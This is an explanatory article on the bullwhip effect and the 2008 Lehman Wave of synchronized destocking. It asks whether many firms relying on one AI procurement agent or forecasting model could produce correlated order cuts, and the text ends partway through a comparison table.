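# Could many firms using the same AI purchasing agent cause a synchronized destocking wave like that of 2008?

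## Why do orders swing more than sales?

Firms destock when they buy less than they sell and so run down their inventory. When many firms destock together, companies far from the consumer can lose much more business than the fall in final sales would explain. This happened in late 2008, when firms along many supply chains cut their inventories at about the same time. Whether AI software that buys for many firms at once could cause a similar wave is an open question, and nobody has yet documented one. Any answer has to start with ordinary purchasing, especially the bullwhip effect: orders tend to vary more than sales, and the variation tends to grow with distance from the consumer.

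A supply chain consists of tiers, such as retailers, wholesalers and component makers, with raw materials upstream and the final consumer downstream. Fransoo and Udenio (2021), in *The bullwhip effect*, separate two mechanisms. First, a firm's orders to its suppliers tend to vary more than its customers' demand. Second, this distortion grows at each tier upstream. Jay Forrester of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) described the pattern in the late 1950s. The name "bullwhip" came later, from the way a flick of the wrist travels down a whip.

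### The order-up-to rule

A firm's lead time is the delay between placing an order and receiving the goods. Its inventory position is the stock on hand plus goods ordered but not yet received, minus orders it still owes to customers. Its inventory target is the position it tries to hold, which managers often state in days or weeks of sales. Under an order-up-to rule, the firm orders in each period whatever brings the position back to the target. If the firm was on target a period ago, only two things can have opened a gap since then: customers took goods away, or the target moved. Hence

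order = last period's demand + change in target

A retailer that sells 100 units a week and holds four weeks of sales in stock has a target of 400 units. If weekly sales drop to 90, the target falls to 360. The retailer needs to replace the 90 units it sold, minus the 40 it no longer needs to hold, so it orders 50 instead of the usual 100. A 10% drop in sales has halved its order to the wholesaler.

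Now suppose the wholesaler and the manufacturer that supplies it also started with targets of 400. Both learn that consumer sales have settled at 90, and each lowers its target to 360 and no further.

| Week | Consumer sales | Retailer's orders | Wholesaler's orders | Manufacturer's orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 60 |
| 3 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

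Each tier subtracts its own 40 units from the orders that reach it. In week 1 this would bring the manufacturer's order to minus 30, but an order can't be negative, so the manufacturer orders nothing and carries the surplus into week 2. Over the three weeks after the drop, consumers buy 270 units while the manufacturer orders 150. The wholesaler in this example is unusually well informed. A wholesaler that saw only the retailer's order, and took 50 a week as the new level of demand, would cut its target from 400 to 200 and order nothing. A week later it would order 100, more than consumers are buying.

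The same arithmetic applies when sales rise. Sterman (2015), in *Booms, Busts, and Beer*, simulated a manufacturer that holds stock in proportion to expected sales and needs eight weeks to make its product. When customer orders rose unexpectedly by 20% and stayed there, production starts peaked about four weeks later at more than 42% above their old level. The firm had to meet the higher demand, replace the stock it had used up and then build a larger stock. Sterman concludes that such a firm cannot avoid some temporary amplification, however clever its managers. This need not lead to repeated oscillation, and the simulated firm settled smoothly.

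### Four reasons why a rational buyer amplifies

*Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) gives the fullest account of how sensible decisions can make orders swing more than sales. It starts with four conditions under which orders vary exactly as much as sales. Past demand does not help predict future demand, the supplier can always deliver after a fixed lead time, placing an order has no fixed cost, and the price never changes. The best stock target is then constant, so each order equals the previous period's demand. Dropping the conditions one at a time gives four causes of amplification.

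Demand forecasting comes first, and it is the one behind the retailer's order of 50. Let demand follow

D(t) = d + ρD(t−1) + u(t)

where d is a constant, u(t) is a random shock with variance σ², and ρ measures how far one period's demand carries over into the next. If ρ is above zero, a bad week makes another bad week more likely, and a firm that minimises its costs lowers its target. Writing z for the order and ν for the lead time, Lee and colleagues derive the best order:

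z(t) = D(t−1) + [ρ(1 − ρ^(ν+1)) / (1 − ρ)] × [D(t−1) − D(t−2)]

This is the order-up-to rule with the change in target worked out. Their Theorem 1 has two parts. If 0 < ρ < 1, orders vary strictly more than sales, and the variance of orders rises strictly with the lead time. In symbols,

Var(z) = Var(D) + 2ρ(1 − ρ^(ν+1))(1 − ρ^(ν+2))σ² / [(1 + ρ)(1 − ρ)²]

With ρ = 0.5, the variance of orders is 1.75 times that of demand when the lead time is zero and about 2.9 times when it is four periods. The ratio rises because the inventory target has to cover expected sales until the next order can arrive. With a longer lead time, a given change in the forecast therefore moves the target by more units.

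The retailer in the example treats every change as permanent, which is the limit as ρ approaches 1. The first bracket then approaches ν + 1, so with a lead time of three weeks, a fall of 10 units in sales lowers the target by 40. If the retailer had expected only half of the change to persist from one week to the next, it would have ordered about 81 units instead of 50. The size of the swing therefore depends heavily on how long the buyer expects a change to last, and many firms using the same forecasting model would all base that expectation on it.

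Lee and colleagues assume in their proof that a firm can return surplus stock at no cost, so an order may be negative. They argue that this assumption matters little when average demand is large or when lead times, shocks and carry-over are small. It does matter in a sudden collapse, because orders stop at zero and firms work off the rest of the surplus over the following weeks.

Shortage gaming is the second cause. When a manufacturer cannot fill every order and rations its supply in proportion to order size, each retailer gains by ordering more than it needs. Lee and colleagues note that a rise in demand triggers this gaming, so it would not by itself start a destocking wave, but it could deepen one. Fransoo and Udenio point out that customers who inflated their orders typically cancel the excess once the supplier catches up. The supplier then loses orders that never reflected real demand.

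Order batching arises when each order carries a fixed cost, such as paperwork or a truck trip, so a firm combines its needs into one order every few weeks. Its supplier receives no orders for weeks and then a large one, and these swings are larger when many customers order on the same day.

Finally, a price change can move the buyer's stock target without any change in sales, because the buyer aims to hold more stock when the price is low than when it is high. In a numerical example by Lee and colleagues, a retailer stocks up to 100 units at the low price and then buys nothing until its stock has fallen below 30, although consumer demand follows the same pattern throughout.

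### The beer game

Before this work, the best-known explanation blamed the buyers. Its evidence came from the Beer Distribution Game, a classroom simulation that Forrester originally developed. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they fill incoming orders from stock and place an order with the player upstream, and the goods take several weeks to arrive. Each case held in stock costs 50 cents a week, and each case on backorder costs a dollar a week. The players can't talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what consumers buy. Consumer demand is four cases a week until week 5, when it rises to eight and stays there.

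Sterman's 1987 working paper, *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, analysed eleven such games with 44 players, including students and senior executives. The average team's costs were ten times those under a simple benchmark rule. Consumer demand rose by four cases a week, but factory orders climbed from four to an average peak of 32, and their variance was 5.5 times that of the retailers' orders. When the goods arrived, inventories overshot and players slashed their orders, often to zero for long stretches.

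To find out why, Sterman fitted a decision rule to each player:

order = expected demand + α × (desired stock − stock on hand − β × goods on order)

Here α is the share of any shortfall that the player tries to correct each week, and β is the share of goods on order that the player takes into account. The "desired stock" also includes an allowance for goods on order, and orders cannot fall below zero. When α and β both equal 1, the formula is an order-up-to rule. The fitted rule explained 71% of the variance in orders. The average β was 0.34, which means players largely neglected what they had already ordered. One factory player, whose β was zero, ordered about two thirds of the same shortfall three weeks running before the first delivery came. Their orders peaked at 50 cases a week, and their stock later reached 69. Another player, who fully counted goods on order, placed orders that swung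 slightly less than the orders they received.

Lee and colleagues accept that players neglect goods on order, but they doubt that this fully explains the swings. Someone who doesn't know the pattern of demand is right to treat a jump as news and raise the forecast, and Theorem 1 then predicts amplification even if nobody makes an error. In later experiments, reported in *Order Stability in Supply Chains*, Croson, Donohue and colleagues removed this uncertainty by fixing demand at four cases a week and telling every player. The game also started in balance, so each player needed only to pass on the order received. Orders still oscillated and grew upstream, and the vast majority of players still gave too little weight to goods on order. In a further experiment, the researchers replaced a player's three partners with software that followed the best policy. The swings shrank significantly, though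 most of the human players still neglected goods on order.

People therefore do neglect goods already on order, at least in the laboratory. Sterman suggested that this happens in real markets because the goods on order are spread among competitors, and each firm is largely unaware of what the others have on order. He did not believe that managers forget their own purchase orders.

Purchasing software that kept a perfect count of outstanding orders would eliminate the error that Sterman measured, although it still could not see rivals' orders. It would not remove the four causes of order swings that Lee and colleagues identify, because those result from buying well. Experiments can test whether AI models playing the beer game keep such a count.

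### How common the effect is

Outside the classroom, the evidence is more mixed. *In Search of the Bullwhip Effect* (Cachon, Randall and Schmidt, 2007) compared the variance of goods flowing into US industries with the variance of those industries' sales. Inflows varied more than sales in wholesale industries, but generally not in retail industries or in most manufacturing industries. Seasonality accounted for part of the difference. Highly seasonal industries tended to take in goods more evenly than they sold them, since a firm that knows December will be busy can build up stock in the autumn.

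*Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect* (Bray and Mendelson, 2012) examined firm-level data from more than 4,000 public US companies from 1974 to 2008 and found the bullwhip effect in 65% of them. The variance of orders exceeded the variance of demand by an average of 15.8%, with a median of 6.7%. Manufacturers averaged nearly 20%, while retailers as a group showed no amplification. The overall average fell by a third after 1994.

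These numbers are modest beside those from the beer game, where a factor of 5.5 over the three steps from retailer to factory is about 1.8 per step, against roughly 1.16 for the average firm. Part of the gap may come from measurement. Bray and Mendelson used quarterly accounts, and *Bullwhip Effect Measurement and Its Implications* (Chen and Lee, 2012) shows that combining data over long periods, or across products or locations, can hide swings at the level where people place orders. *Masking the bullwhip effect in retail* supports this with weekly, product-level data from a maker of consumer packaged goods. *Measuring the bullwhip effect* (Chen, Luo and Shang, 2017) also notes that the theory is about orders and demand, whereas most empirical studies measure shipments and sales.

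When Bray and Mendelson pooled firms into successively broader industry groups, the average amplification shrank from 15.8% for single firms to 5.5%, then 1.2%, and finally −1.7% for the broadest groups. They explain that one firm's surge offsets another's cut, while seasonal patterns, which firms share and tend to smooth, survive the pooling. Suppliers may be protected in a similar way. Osadchiy, Schmidt and Wu (2021), in *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Networks*, found that most firms order more variably than they sell, yet the total demand that reaches upstream suppliers does not become correspondingly more volatile. They attribute part of the smoothing to averaging over many customers and part to suppliers gaining and losing customers over time.

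So the chain in the table, with one customer per tier, exaggerates the order swings a typical supplier sees in a typical year. But averaging across customers smooths orders only while the customers' swings are largely independent. If a shock or a decision rule moves many buyers in the same week, having more customers won't smooth out the swings.

### Orders, forecasts and targets

An AI procurement agent is software built on an AI model that chooses suppliers, quantities or timing with limited human review. Firms delegated ordering before AI. Under vendor-managed inventory, the supplier decides when to restock its customer's shelves. Lee and colleagues cite the arrangement between Procter & Gamble and Wal-Mart, and recommend the practice as a remedy because a single planner who sees consumer sales and places orders for several tiers of the supply chain doesn't have to guess demand from distorted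 orders. Copies of one AI agent working for separate firms would not automatically bring that benefit, because each copy might have access only to its own client's records.

The effect such an agent could have on its suppliers depends on which term of the order-up-to rule it controls. If managers fix the target at 400 units and the agent only places orders, it can buy a little early or late, and it can hurt one supplier by switching to another. But any purchase it skips leaves stock below the target, and the agent must make up the shortfall later, so total purchases keep pace with sales.

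An agent that can change the inventory target can cut orders even when sales are steady. If sales hold at 100 a week and the agent lowers the target from four weeks of sales to three, the target falls by 100 and that week's order is 100 − 100 = 0. The supplier loses a week of business and doesn't recover it unless the agent raises the target again.

Many firms could give the agent this authority without noticing. If managers set the stock target at four weeks of expected sales and let the agent forecast sales, the agent changes the target every time it revises the forecast. Lowering the forecast from 100 to 90 units a week cuts the next order by 40 units, whether or not sales have fallen.

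## What was the Lehman Wave, and what synchronized it?

Lehman Brothers, then the fourth-largest investment bank in the United States, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. Interest rates on loans between banks jumped, and banks began recalling credit from companies. Researchers at Eindhoven University of Technology and Royal DSM, a Dutch chemical company, coined the term Lehman Wave for the swing in industrial orders that followed, which they attributed to synchronized destocking along supply chains.

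### From the credit squeeze to the second dip

A company that can't borrow can still raise cash by selling its inventory without replacing it. At the time, the consulting firm McKinsey described a "dash for cash" in which companies that had lost their usual financing were desperate to shed inventory. McKinsey also noted that firms had stockpiled materials while commodity prices were rising, and that once prices fell, they had a reason to postpone orders and wait for lower prices.

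Firms could cut some kinds of stock faster than others. In *Stockbuilding* (2012), the European Central Bank (ECB) traced the timing with surveys of purchasing managers. Euro-area manufacturers began running down their stocks of inputs, and retailers their stocks of goods, as early as September 2008, which buyers can do quickly by delaying or cancelling orders. Manufacturers' stocks of finished goods kept growing until mid-December, because cutting production takes longer and costs more. The ECB concluded that voluntary destocking by buyers had contributed to an involuntary build-up at their suppliers.

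As customers cancelled more orders, suppliers delayed production, cut their inventories and waited for firm orders before buying raw materials, according to Supply Chain Xchange, a trade publication. *Inventory agility upon demand shocks* (Udenio, Hoberg and Fransoo, 2018) reports that manufacturing sales fell by 39% within three quarters of the bankruptcy. Imports and exports fell in all 104 countries for which the World Trade Organization reported data. Most of these countries had banking sectors too simple to have taken part in the practices that brought Lehman down, according to a column on the economics site VoxEU.

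Suppliers of basic materials saw their volumes bottom out around March 2009, down by half or more. That estimate comes from Flostock's *Lehman Wave explains price swings in the Commodity Super Cycle* (2013), a blog post by Robert Peels, one of the researchers who named the wave. The trade of most rich countries reached its low point in May.

Orders began to recover before firms had finished destocking. A firm that sells 100 units a week and runs its stock down by 20 buys 80. If it runs its stock down by only 10 the next week, it buys 90, so its supplier's sales grow even though the firm is still destocking. Moeller (2009) reported in *U.S. Factory Inventory Decumulation Rate Still Strong* that U.S. factory inventories were still shrinking by about 1% a month in September 2009. *Inventories in the crisis*, a study of the worldwide drawdown, reports that slower destocking from mid-2009 contributed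 to a V-shaped recovery. According to Flostock, firms then discovered that they had cut too far, because consumers had kept buying at an almost normal rate. The firms' restocking pushed volumes up so sharply between 2009 and 2011 that some goods ran short.

Some markets had a second dip. Peels, Udenio and colleagues describe one among suppliers to the construction trade in *Lehman Wave shakes the Chemical industry*. Construction was 15% lower in 2009 than in 2007, but the sales volumes of suppliers far upstream fell by 30% to 50%, returned to about their original level, and then fell again.

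### Active and reactive destocking

To explain this pattern, the researchers distinguished two kinds of destocking. Active destocking is a decision to hold less inventory per unit of sales. Financial executives or general managers usually make this decision to free up cash. Reactive destocking is a fall in inventory in line with lower expected sales, so the ratio of inventory to sales stays the same. Staff who manage stock do this routinely, without special instructions. Under an order-up-to rule, a firm that cuts its cover from four weeks of sales to three is destocking actively. If it keeps four weeks of cover but expects to sell less each week, it is destocking reactively. One firm's active destocking can set off reactive destocking at its supplier, which sees only that orders have fallen.

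The usual illustration assumes a chain that holds 250 days of sales between a raw-material supplier and the consumer. A molecule that leaves the supplier's warehouse then takes at least 250 days to reach a consumer. Suppose every firm in the chain cuts its stock by 12% while consumers go on buying as before. The chain sheds

250 × 0.12 = 30 days of sales

and the supplier at the top loses 30 days of orders. If the firms spread the cut over three months, the supplier loses 30 of about 90 days of business, or a third of its sales. If they all cut at once, the supplier stands still for a month. A firm halfway along the chain, with 125 days of stock between it and the consumer, loses only 15 days of orders, or a sixth of its sales over the same three months. The loss grows upstream even though each firm has made the same modest cut.

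Reactive destocking deepens the dip. After the 12% cut, the chain holds 220 days of sales in stock. If consumers then buy 5% less and every firm expects this to last, the firms cut their stocks by another 11 days of sales at the old rate. The supplier also loses 4.5 days of sales over three months because consumers are buying less. Including the 30 days lost to the 12% cut, the supplier loses 45.5 of 90 days of sales, or about half.

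The depth of the dip in a supplier's sales in 2008 is not enough to tell whether its customers had lowered their inventory targets relative to sales. Suppose that no firm destocked actively, but final sales fell by 15% at once and every firm expected them to stay at that level. By the same arithmetic, the 250-day chain would shed 37.5 days of stock, and lower consumption would reduce the supplier's sales by another 13.5 days' worth. Its sales over three months would be 57% lower, which is a larger drop than the suppliers to construction had. Timing is more informative, because active destocking can cut the supplier's orders before consumers buy any less.

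In January 2009 there were no reliable public figures on inventories in its markets, so DSM NeoResins+, a DSM unit that makes resins for paint, set up 50 telephone interviews along its supply chains. The interviewers asked distributors, paint makers, firms that paint parts for others, parts producers, equipment manufacturers and retailers about sales, inventory levels and changes in inventory policy. Peels and colleagues report that the unit's sales had dropped sharply in the last months of 2008, while sales in end markets such as construction and retail had not yet fallen substantially. They add that a newspaper survey and many companies' quarterly reports later confirmed this. This is the most direct evidence for active destocking in the Eindhoven research, although 50 interviews around one supplier's markets are a small basis for a claim about the whole economy.

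### The Eindhoven model

Peels, Maximiliano Udenio, Jan Fransoo and several co-authors turned the explanation into a simulation in a working paper, *Responding to the Lehman Wave* (2009). They used system dynamics, a method that tracks how stocks and flows change over time. Udenio, Fransoo and Peels published the work in a journal as *Destocking, the bullwhip effect, and the credit crisis* (2015).

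The model treats all the firms in a tier as one. Its parameters describe the structure of the chain, its operations and the behaviour of the people who place orders. The disturbance comes from inside the chain, when firms lower their inventory targets at the same time after the Lehman bankruptcy to preserve cash. Final demand is a separate input, so a supplier's simulated sales depend on both what its end market buys and how much the tiers in between add to or take from their stocks.

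Udenio, Fransoo and Peels calibrated the model for four business units of a major chemical company in the Netherlands, each four to five tiers upstream from the consumer. They report that it closely fit the units' sales after the collapse. They checked how sensitive the results were to errors in the behavioural parameters and tested the destocking hypothesis against an alternative model.

A good fit makes a synchronized cut in targets a credible cause of the pattern. It is weaker evidence that the cut was as large as assumed, since all four units belonged to one company and went through the same crisis. In the Flostock post, Peels wrote that he based the assumed cut of 10% on anecdotal evidence and common sense. He also had an interest in the model's success. He worked for Royal DSM during the research, as he mentions in *The amazing influence of inventory on the economy*, and later founded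 Flostock, a forecasting consultancy that grew out of the collaboration with Eindhoven.

Forecasts are a harder test of the model, because nobody can adjust them to events that have not happened yet. The 2009 working paper recommended using the model to predict sales in 2010. *More than a crystal ball* (Vlak, Peels and Udenio, 2014) compared a forecast from 2009 with the actual sales of one market segment of DSM Coating Resins. The forecast stayed accurate until 2012 and began to fail when construction, the segment's end market, fell much further than the industry had expected in 2009. DSM had acted on the forecast by opening new capacity in the middle of the crisis, keeping crucial staff, building stock in time and securing raw materials.

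Three years of accuracy is impressive for an industrial forecast, but Vlak and colleagues concede that the good match in 2010 and 2011 was partly luck. The original parameters came from experts' knowledge of the industry. Flostock then built a new model, entered the actual construction figures and adjusted the parameters slightly. This version closely reproduced sales from 2008 to 2013, but its builders already knew the outcome when they adjusted it.

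### Why one market swung for four years

Sales in that segment oscillated for more than four years, and the swings shrank by only about 40% a year. At that rate, a swing still has about 13% of its original size after four years. Vlak and colleagues attribute the persistence to long lead times, probably for painted parts made to measure, and to firms' strong tendency to underestimate what they had already ordered. Sterman measured the same neglect of goods on order in the beer game. *Destocking, the Bullwhip Effect, and the Credit Crisis*, an earlier version of the 2015 article, also found the sales data consistent with those experiments.

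A single firm can produce such a swing. Suppose it sells 100 units every week, each order takes three weeks to arrive, and the firm decides to cut its stock from 400 units to 300. Each week it orders 100 units to replace its sales, minus half of any stock above 300 or plus half of any shortfall below 300. It ignores goods already on order.

| Week | Goods received | Stock after sales | New order |
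|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 400 | 50 |
| 4 | 50 | 350 | 75 |
| 7 | 75 | 225 | 138 |
| 10 | 138 | 288 | 106 |
| 13 | 106 | 356 | 72 |
| 16 | 72 | 291 | 105 |

The firm wanted to remove 100 units. But the goods arriving in weeks 2 and 3 were ordered before the decision, so its stock stays at 400 and it orders only 50 each week. By the time the first reduced delivery arrives in week 4, the firm has held back 150 units. Stock falls to 225 by week 7. The firm then orders too much for several weeks, overshoots its target in the other direction and cuts again. Its supplier sees orders dip, rebound above the normal level and dip again, although consumers never changed what they bought. A firm that counted its outstanding orders would have held back 50 units in the first week, 25 in the second and 12.5 in the third, approaching a total of 100 without overshooting.

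Most of the company's resin segments experienced the Lehman Wave, but most of those settled in under four years. A later dip could also have a separate cause. Euro-area firms resumed destocking in mid-2011, and the ECB blamed a deteriorating outlook and tighter financing conditions at that time. When new bad news arrives just as a damped wave would be turning down, it is hard to tell from sales figures alone which caused the dip.

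### Did firms really cut together?

*Supply chain dynamics after the credit crisis* (2013), Kühne Logistics University's announcement of a lecture by Fransoo, makes the synchronization claim most boldly. It states that after Lehman collapsed, "virtually all companies" decided to cut inventories drastically because cash was limited.

Fransoo's later work with Udenio and Kai Hoberg found a much less uniform response. They studied 1,263 public US manufacturers from 2005 to 2011 and measured inventories by how many days the stock would last at the current rate of use. At the beginning of the crisis, the median rose by 14% over the previous year and the mean by 18%. According to idw's *How to avoid US$106bn excess inventories in the next economic crisis* (2018), a press release on the study, average days of supply peaked a year into the crisis and typically took 18 months to recover, and these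 firms' excess stock came to about $106 billion.

Firms differed widely in how they adjusted their inventories, even within one industry. Harley-Davidson, Ford and the parts maker Dana suffered comparable collapses in sales. One year into the crisis, Ford had cut its days of inventory by 33%. Dana's returned fairly quickly to their earlier level. Harley-Davidson's inventories had settled 30% above their pre-crisis level as of the second quarter of 2010. Udenio, Hoberg and Fransoo found that a firm's motivation, which they measured by its gross margin and liquidity, and its capabilities were key factors in how well it kept inventory in line with sales.

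Days of supply can rise even when firms have lowered their targets. If sales fall by 30% and stock stays the same, days of supply rise by 43%, so a firm has to cut its stock by 30% to keep days of supply constant. And when customers cut their orders faster than a firm can cut production, its stock grows however low its target is. The ECB found signs that European firms did lower their targets. In early 2009, manufacturers kept describing their stocks of finished goods as too high even while they were reducing them. The ECB suggested that this was because firms were lowering their targets at the same time.

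The order in which retailers and wholesalers moved is harder to reconcile with a single simultaneous cut. *Inventory management and the bullwhip effect during the 2007-2009 recession* (2010) used monthly US data and found that retailers responded quickly and fairly conservatively, while wholesalers responded late and drastically. Retail inventories had been declining steadily since August 2008, according to Haver Analytics' *U.S. Business Inventories Slip After Two-Month Increase* (2010), so retailers may have begun cutting before Lehman failed. The wholesalers' late and drastic cuts look more like an ordinary bullwhip effect passed up from retailers.

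The evidence on timing is not decisive, because a wholesaler may cut its orders promptly and still see its stock fall late if retailers have cut theirs by more. Both processes were probably at work. Many firms needed cash in the same months, and those further upstream also had to respond to lost orders. A destocking wave can therefore happen without every firm behaving alike, as long as enough buyers cut their orders within a short period.

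### How much did inventories matter?

International trade collapsed in the same months. Real world trade fell by about 15% between the first quarter of 2008 and the first quarter of 2009, roughly four times the fall in world output. Almost all of the fall happened in two quarters, and it affected all major emerging and developing countries at the same time. *The Great Trade Collapse* (Bems, Johnson and Yi, 2012), a survey of the research, concludes that the main cause was a fall in final spending, concentrated on durable goods such as cars and machinery, which countries trade heavily. Inventory adjustment probably amplified the effect, and the survey gives financial shocks a secondary role. *Trade and the Global Recession* (Eaton, Kortum and colleagues, 2016) uses a model of 21 countries and similarly attributes most of the collapse to a shift in spending away from traded goods.

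*The Great Trade Collapse of 2008-09* (Alessandria, Kaboski and Midrigan, 2010) finds a larger role for inventories. It calculates that US imports over the year to August 2009 were $238 billion lower than they would have been at the previous summer's rate. US business inventories fell by about $100 billion over the same year. If firms met demand from this stock instead of importing, inventories might account for nearly 40% of the fall in imports. The true share may be smaller because, as the paper notes, part of the stock consisted of domestic goods.

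Cars give a cleaner measure, because separate figures exist for imports and for sales of imported cars. Between February and August 2009, at the worst of the slump, US imports of cars from outside North America were about 54% below their level in the second quarter of 2008. Sales of those cars were down only about 26%, and importers and dealers met the difference from stock.

Events in the car market came in a different order from the one DSM reported for paint. Car sales began falling in mid-2008, unsold cars piled up, and then imports collapsed in January 2009. This looks like delayed reactive destocking, which doesn't require a decision to hold fewer cars per sale. Alessandria and colleagues found similar dynamics in the US car market of the mid-1970s. They also compared seven US recessions and found that imports responded less than usual in 2008-09, after allowing for the depth of the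 downturn. They conclude that the size of the shock, more than its financial nature, explains the fall in trade.

This seriously challenges the claim that a rush for cash set off the wave. If ordinary recessions produce the same pattern, a large enough fall in demand could have produced much of the Lehman Wave by itself. But national trade figures combine goods from many tiers, so they can't show whether a particular resin maker lost its orders before its end markets weakened.

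Estimates also depend heavily on what the economist is trying to explain. In a VoxEU column, Yilmazkuday (2019) tries to explain the gap between actual US imports and the imports a simple demand model predicts. Retail inventories explain 47% of the collapse in his model and 57% of the recovery, while trade finance explains 5% and 10%. These shares are consistent with the finding that spending was the main driver, because they apply only to the part of the collapse that ordinary demand doesn't explain. But the model also attributes 28% of the collapse to protectionist policies, which Bems and colleagues judge to have played essentially no role. Levchenko, Lewis and Tesar found no relation between an industry's inventories and its fall in trade. Alessandria and colleagues object that this test missed goods held by wholesalers and retailers, who in the US car trade hold nearly four times as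 much stock as manufacturers.

Yilmazkuday's low figure for trade finance doesn't rule out cash-driven destocking. Trade finance covers the cost of paying for shipments, which his model represents by the risk premium on corporate bonds. If a retailer ran down its stock to save cash, the effect could show up in the inventory share instead.

Inventories may have contributed even more to the fall in total output. *The Role of Inventories in European Business Cycles*, which covers 29 countries from 1999 to 2023, finds that the depletion of inventories accounted for up to 80% of the loss in GDP during the Great Recession and the euro crisis. This figure measures how much of the loss took the form of lower stocks, but it doesn't show whether firms were short of cash or expected to sell less.

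### The common shock

The Eindhoven model assumes that firms across industries lower their inventory targets together because they all face the same shortage of cash. They don't need to watch their competitors or use the same forecasting software. A finance director who learns that the bank is cutting the company's credit line has enough reason to buy less, and thousands of others may get similar news in the same month.

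Research on company finances makes this mechanism plausible. In the model in *Inventory Behavior and Financial Constraints* (Dasgupta, Li and Yan, 2018), firms with limited access to finance carry surplus stock into bad times and then run it down more aggressively than other firms. *Financial Frictions, Trade Credit, and the 2008-09 Global Financial Crisis* (Coulibaly, Sapriza and Zlate, 2012) studied companies in six emerging Asian economies and found that sales fell less at those that were financially stronger before the crisis, even after allowing for the fall in demand.

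Besides the credit shock, many firms saw commodity prices and spending on durable goods fall at the same time. Either decline would have led buyers in different companies to reduce their orders without consulting one another. The evidence that firms responded to a common shock is stronger than the evidence that the shock was purely financial. Managers may also have copied each other's caution, since they were reading the same alarming news, but none of these studies measured imitation, and the fit of the Eindhoven model doesn't depend on it.

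A shock that reaches everyone at once does not always cause a destocking wave. The COVID-19 recession hit many countries together, yet the European study found only limited destocking and an earlier return to restocking. For AI procurement agents to start a wave, a common event would have to lead many of them to lower their inventory targets or sales forecasts within the same few weeks, and their clients would have to let those changes affect orders. This could happen without the agents communicating with one another, and even without a shortage of cash. This is an inference from how destocking worked in 2008, when managers made the decisions and firms as similar as Ford and Harley-Davidson ended up with very different inventories.

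## How does shared software differ from people copying one another?

Several causes, alone or together, can lead firms to cut their orders in the same month. The same bad news may have reached all of them, as it did when credit dried up in 2008. Some firms may have cut first and others copied them. Or they may all use the same decision rule, so that similar data lead to similar orders. A shared rule still needs a common input to trigger the cuts, but that input can be minor, such as an ambiguous survey that human buyers would have read in different ways.

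Economists usually reserve the word herding for imitation. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, describe a herding investor as one who would have invested, but decides not to after seeing others stay out. If investors all sell shares because interest rates have risen, that is "spurious herding", since each is reacting to the news. By this definition, firms that use the same AI model aren't herding, however closely their orders match, and their orders would be just as similar if the firms couldn't see what the others ordered.

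### How copying spreads

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gives the example of 100 people choosing between two restaurants. Initially, restaurant A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each person then gets an equally reliable private tip. Ninety-nine of the tips favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person's tip cancels out the first, so they choose A because of its slight initial advantage. They would have chosen A with either tip, so the third person learns nothing from their choice and is in the same position. All 100 end up at A, although their combined information overwhelmingly favours B.

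People who copy one another can start an informational cascade, as *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) explains. The cascade begins when someone's best choice, given what others have done, no longer depends on their own information.

The same logic can apply to inventories. Suppose sales are equally likely to fall or hold steady next quarter, and a firm should lower its inventory target only if they will fall. Each firm has its own forecast, which is right 70% of the time, and the firms' errors are independent. The firms decide one after another, and each sees the earlier decisions but not the forecasts behind them.

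The first firm follows its forecast. If the second firm's forecast conflicts with the first firm's choice, the evidence is evenly balanced, and it tosses a coin. Suppose both of them cut. The chance of seeing two cuts is

0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × ½) = 0.595 if sales will fall

0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × ½) = 0.195 if sales will hold

If the third firm's own forecast is that sales will hold, it weighs 0.595 × 0.3 against 0.195 × 0.7 and finds a 57% chance that sales will fall. The third firm therefore cuts regardless of its own forecast. The fourth firm learns nothing from that cut, so it also cuts regardless of its forecast, as does every firm after it. By the formulas of Bikhchandani and colleagues, a long line of such firms settles on the wrong choice about 25% of the time.

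A cascade is also easy to break because it rests on so little evidence. In this example, even after a thousand firms have copied the first two, a public report that sales will hold needs to be right only 57% of the time to make firms use their own forecasts again.

In *On the Robustness of Herds*, Chari and Kehoe (2002) discuss two standard objections to these models, the continuous investment critique and the price critique. According to the first, herds disappear if people choose how much to invest, not just whether to invest. Purchase orders are quantities, so other firms could infer from a small cut that the evidence behind it was weak. Chari and Kehoe argue that neither critique is devastating. According to Bikhchandani and Sharma, Chari and Kehoe's earlier work still produced cascades when investors could choose both how much to invest and when.

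A moving price can stop a cascade from starting. Suppose an asset is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, and each investor has a private signal that is right 70% of the time. The first purchase raises the price from 0 to 0.4. A second investor with a bad signal now values the asset at 0 and won't pay 0.4 for it, so the decision still reveals the signal. A firm that buys materials at a fixed contract price doesn't have this safeguard, because the price doesn't move when other firms buy.

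The greater obstacle to copying in purchasing is that firms rarely see their competitors' orders. They may hear of cuts through company results, surveys or gossip, but usually later. A supplier does see its customers' orders, but if it buys less because they are buying less, it is responding to lost sales, not copying them.

Scharfstein and Stein (1990) argue in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that managers may also copy one another to protect their reputations. In their model, able managers tend to receive the same information, while less able managers receive noise. A manager who makes a mistake looks incompetent if no one else made it, but may just look unlucky if everyone did. Following another manager's choice can therefore be safer than acting on contrary evidence. In a comment on that paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) show that such copying doesn't generally require able managers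 to have correlated information.

This motive could also affect which software a firm buys. A purchasing director would find it easier to defend a costly mistake by the market's leading AI agent than one by an obscure competitor. That is speculation, but it suggests how people copying one another could lead firms to adopt the same purchasing rule.

### One model for every firm

In 2023 Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, warned that AI could promote herding because many people would be getting "the same signal from a base model or data aggregator" (quoted in Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2026). Such herding is closer to following a shared rule than to imitation, because nobody needs to see what anyone else is doing.

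Suppose the firms in the example replace their separate forecasts with a single model, which is also right 70% of the time and gives every firm the same answer. There is now a 30% chance that they all make the same mistake. For ten firms, the three arrangements compare as follows.

| How the ten firms decide | Chance that all ten are wrong | Average number wrong |
|---|---|---|
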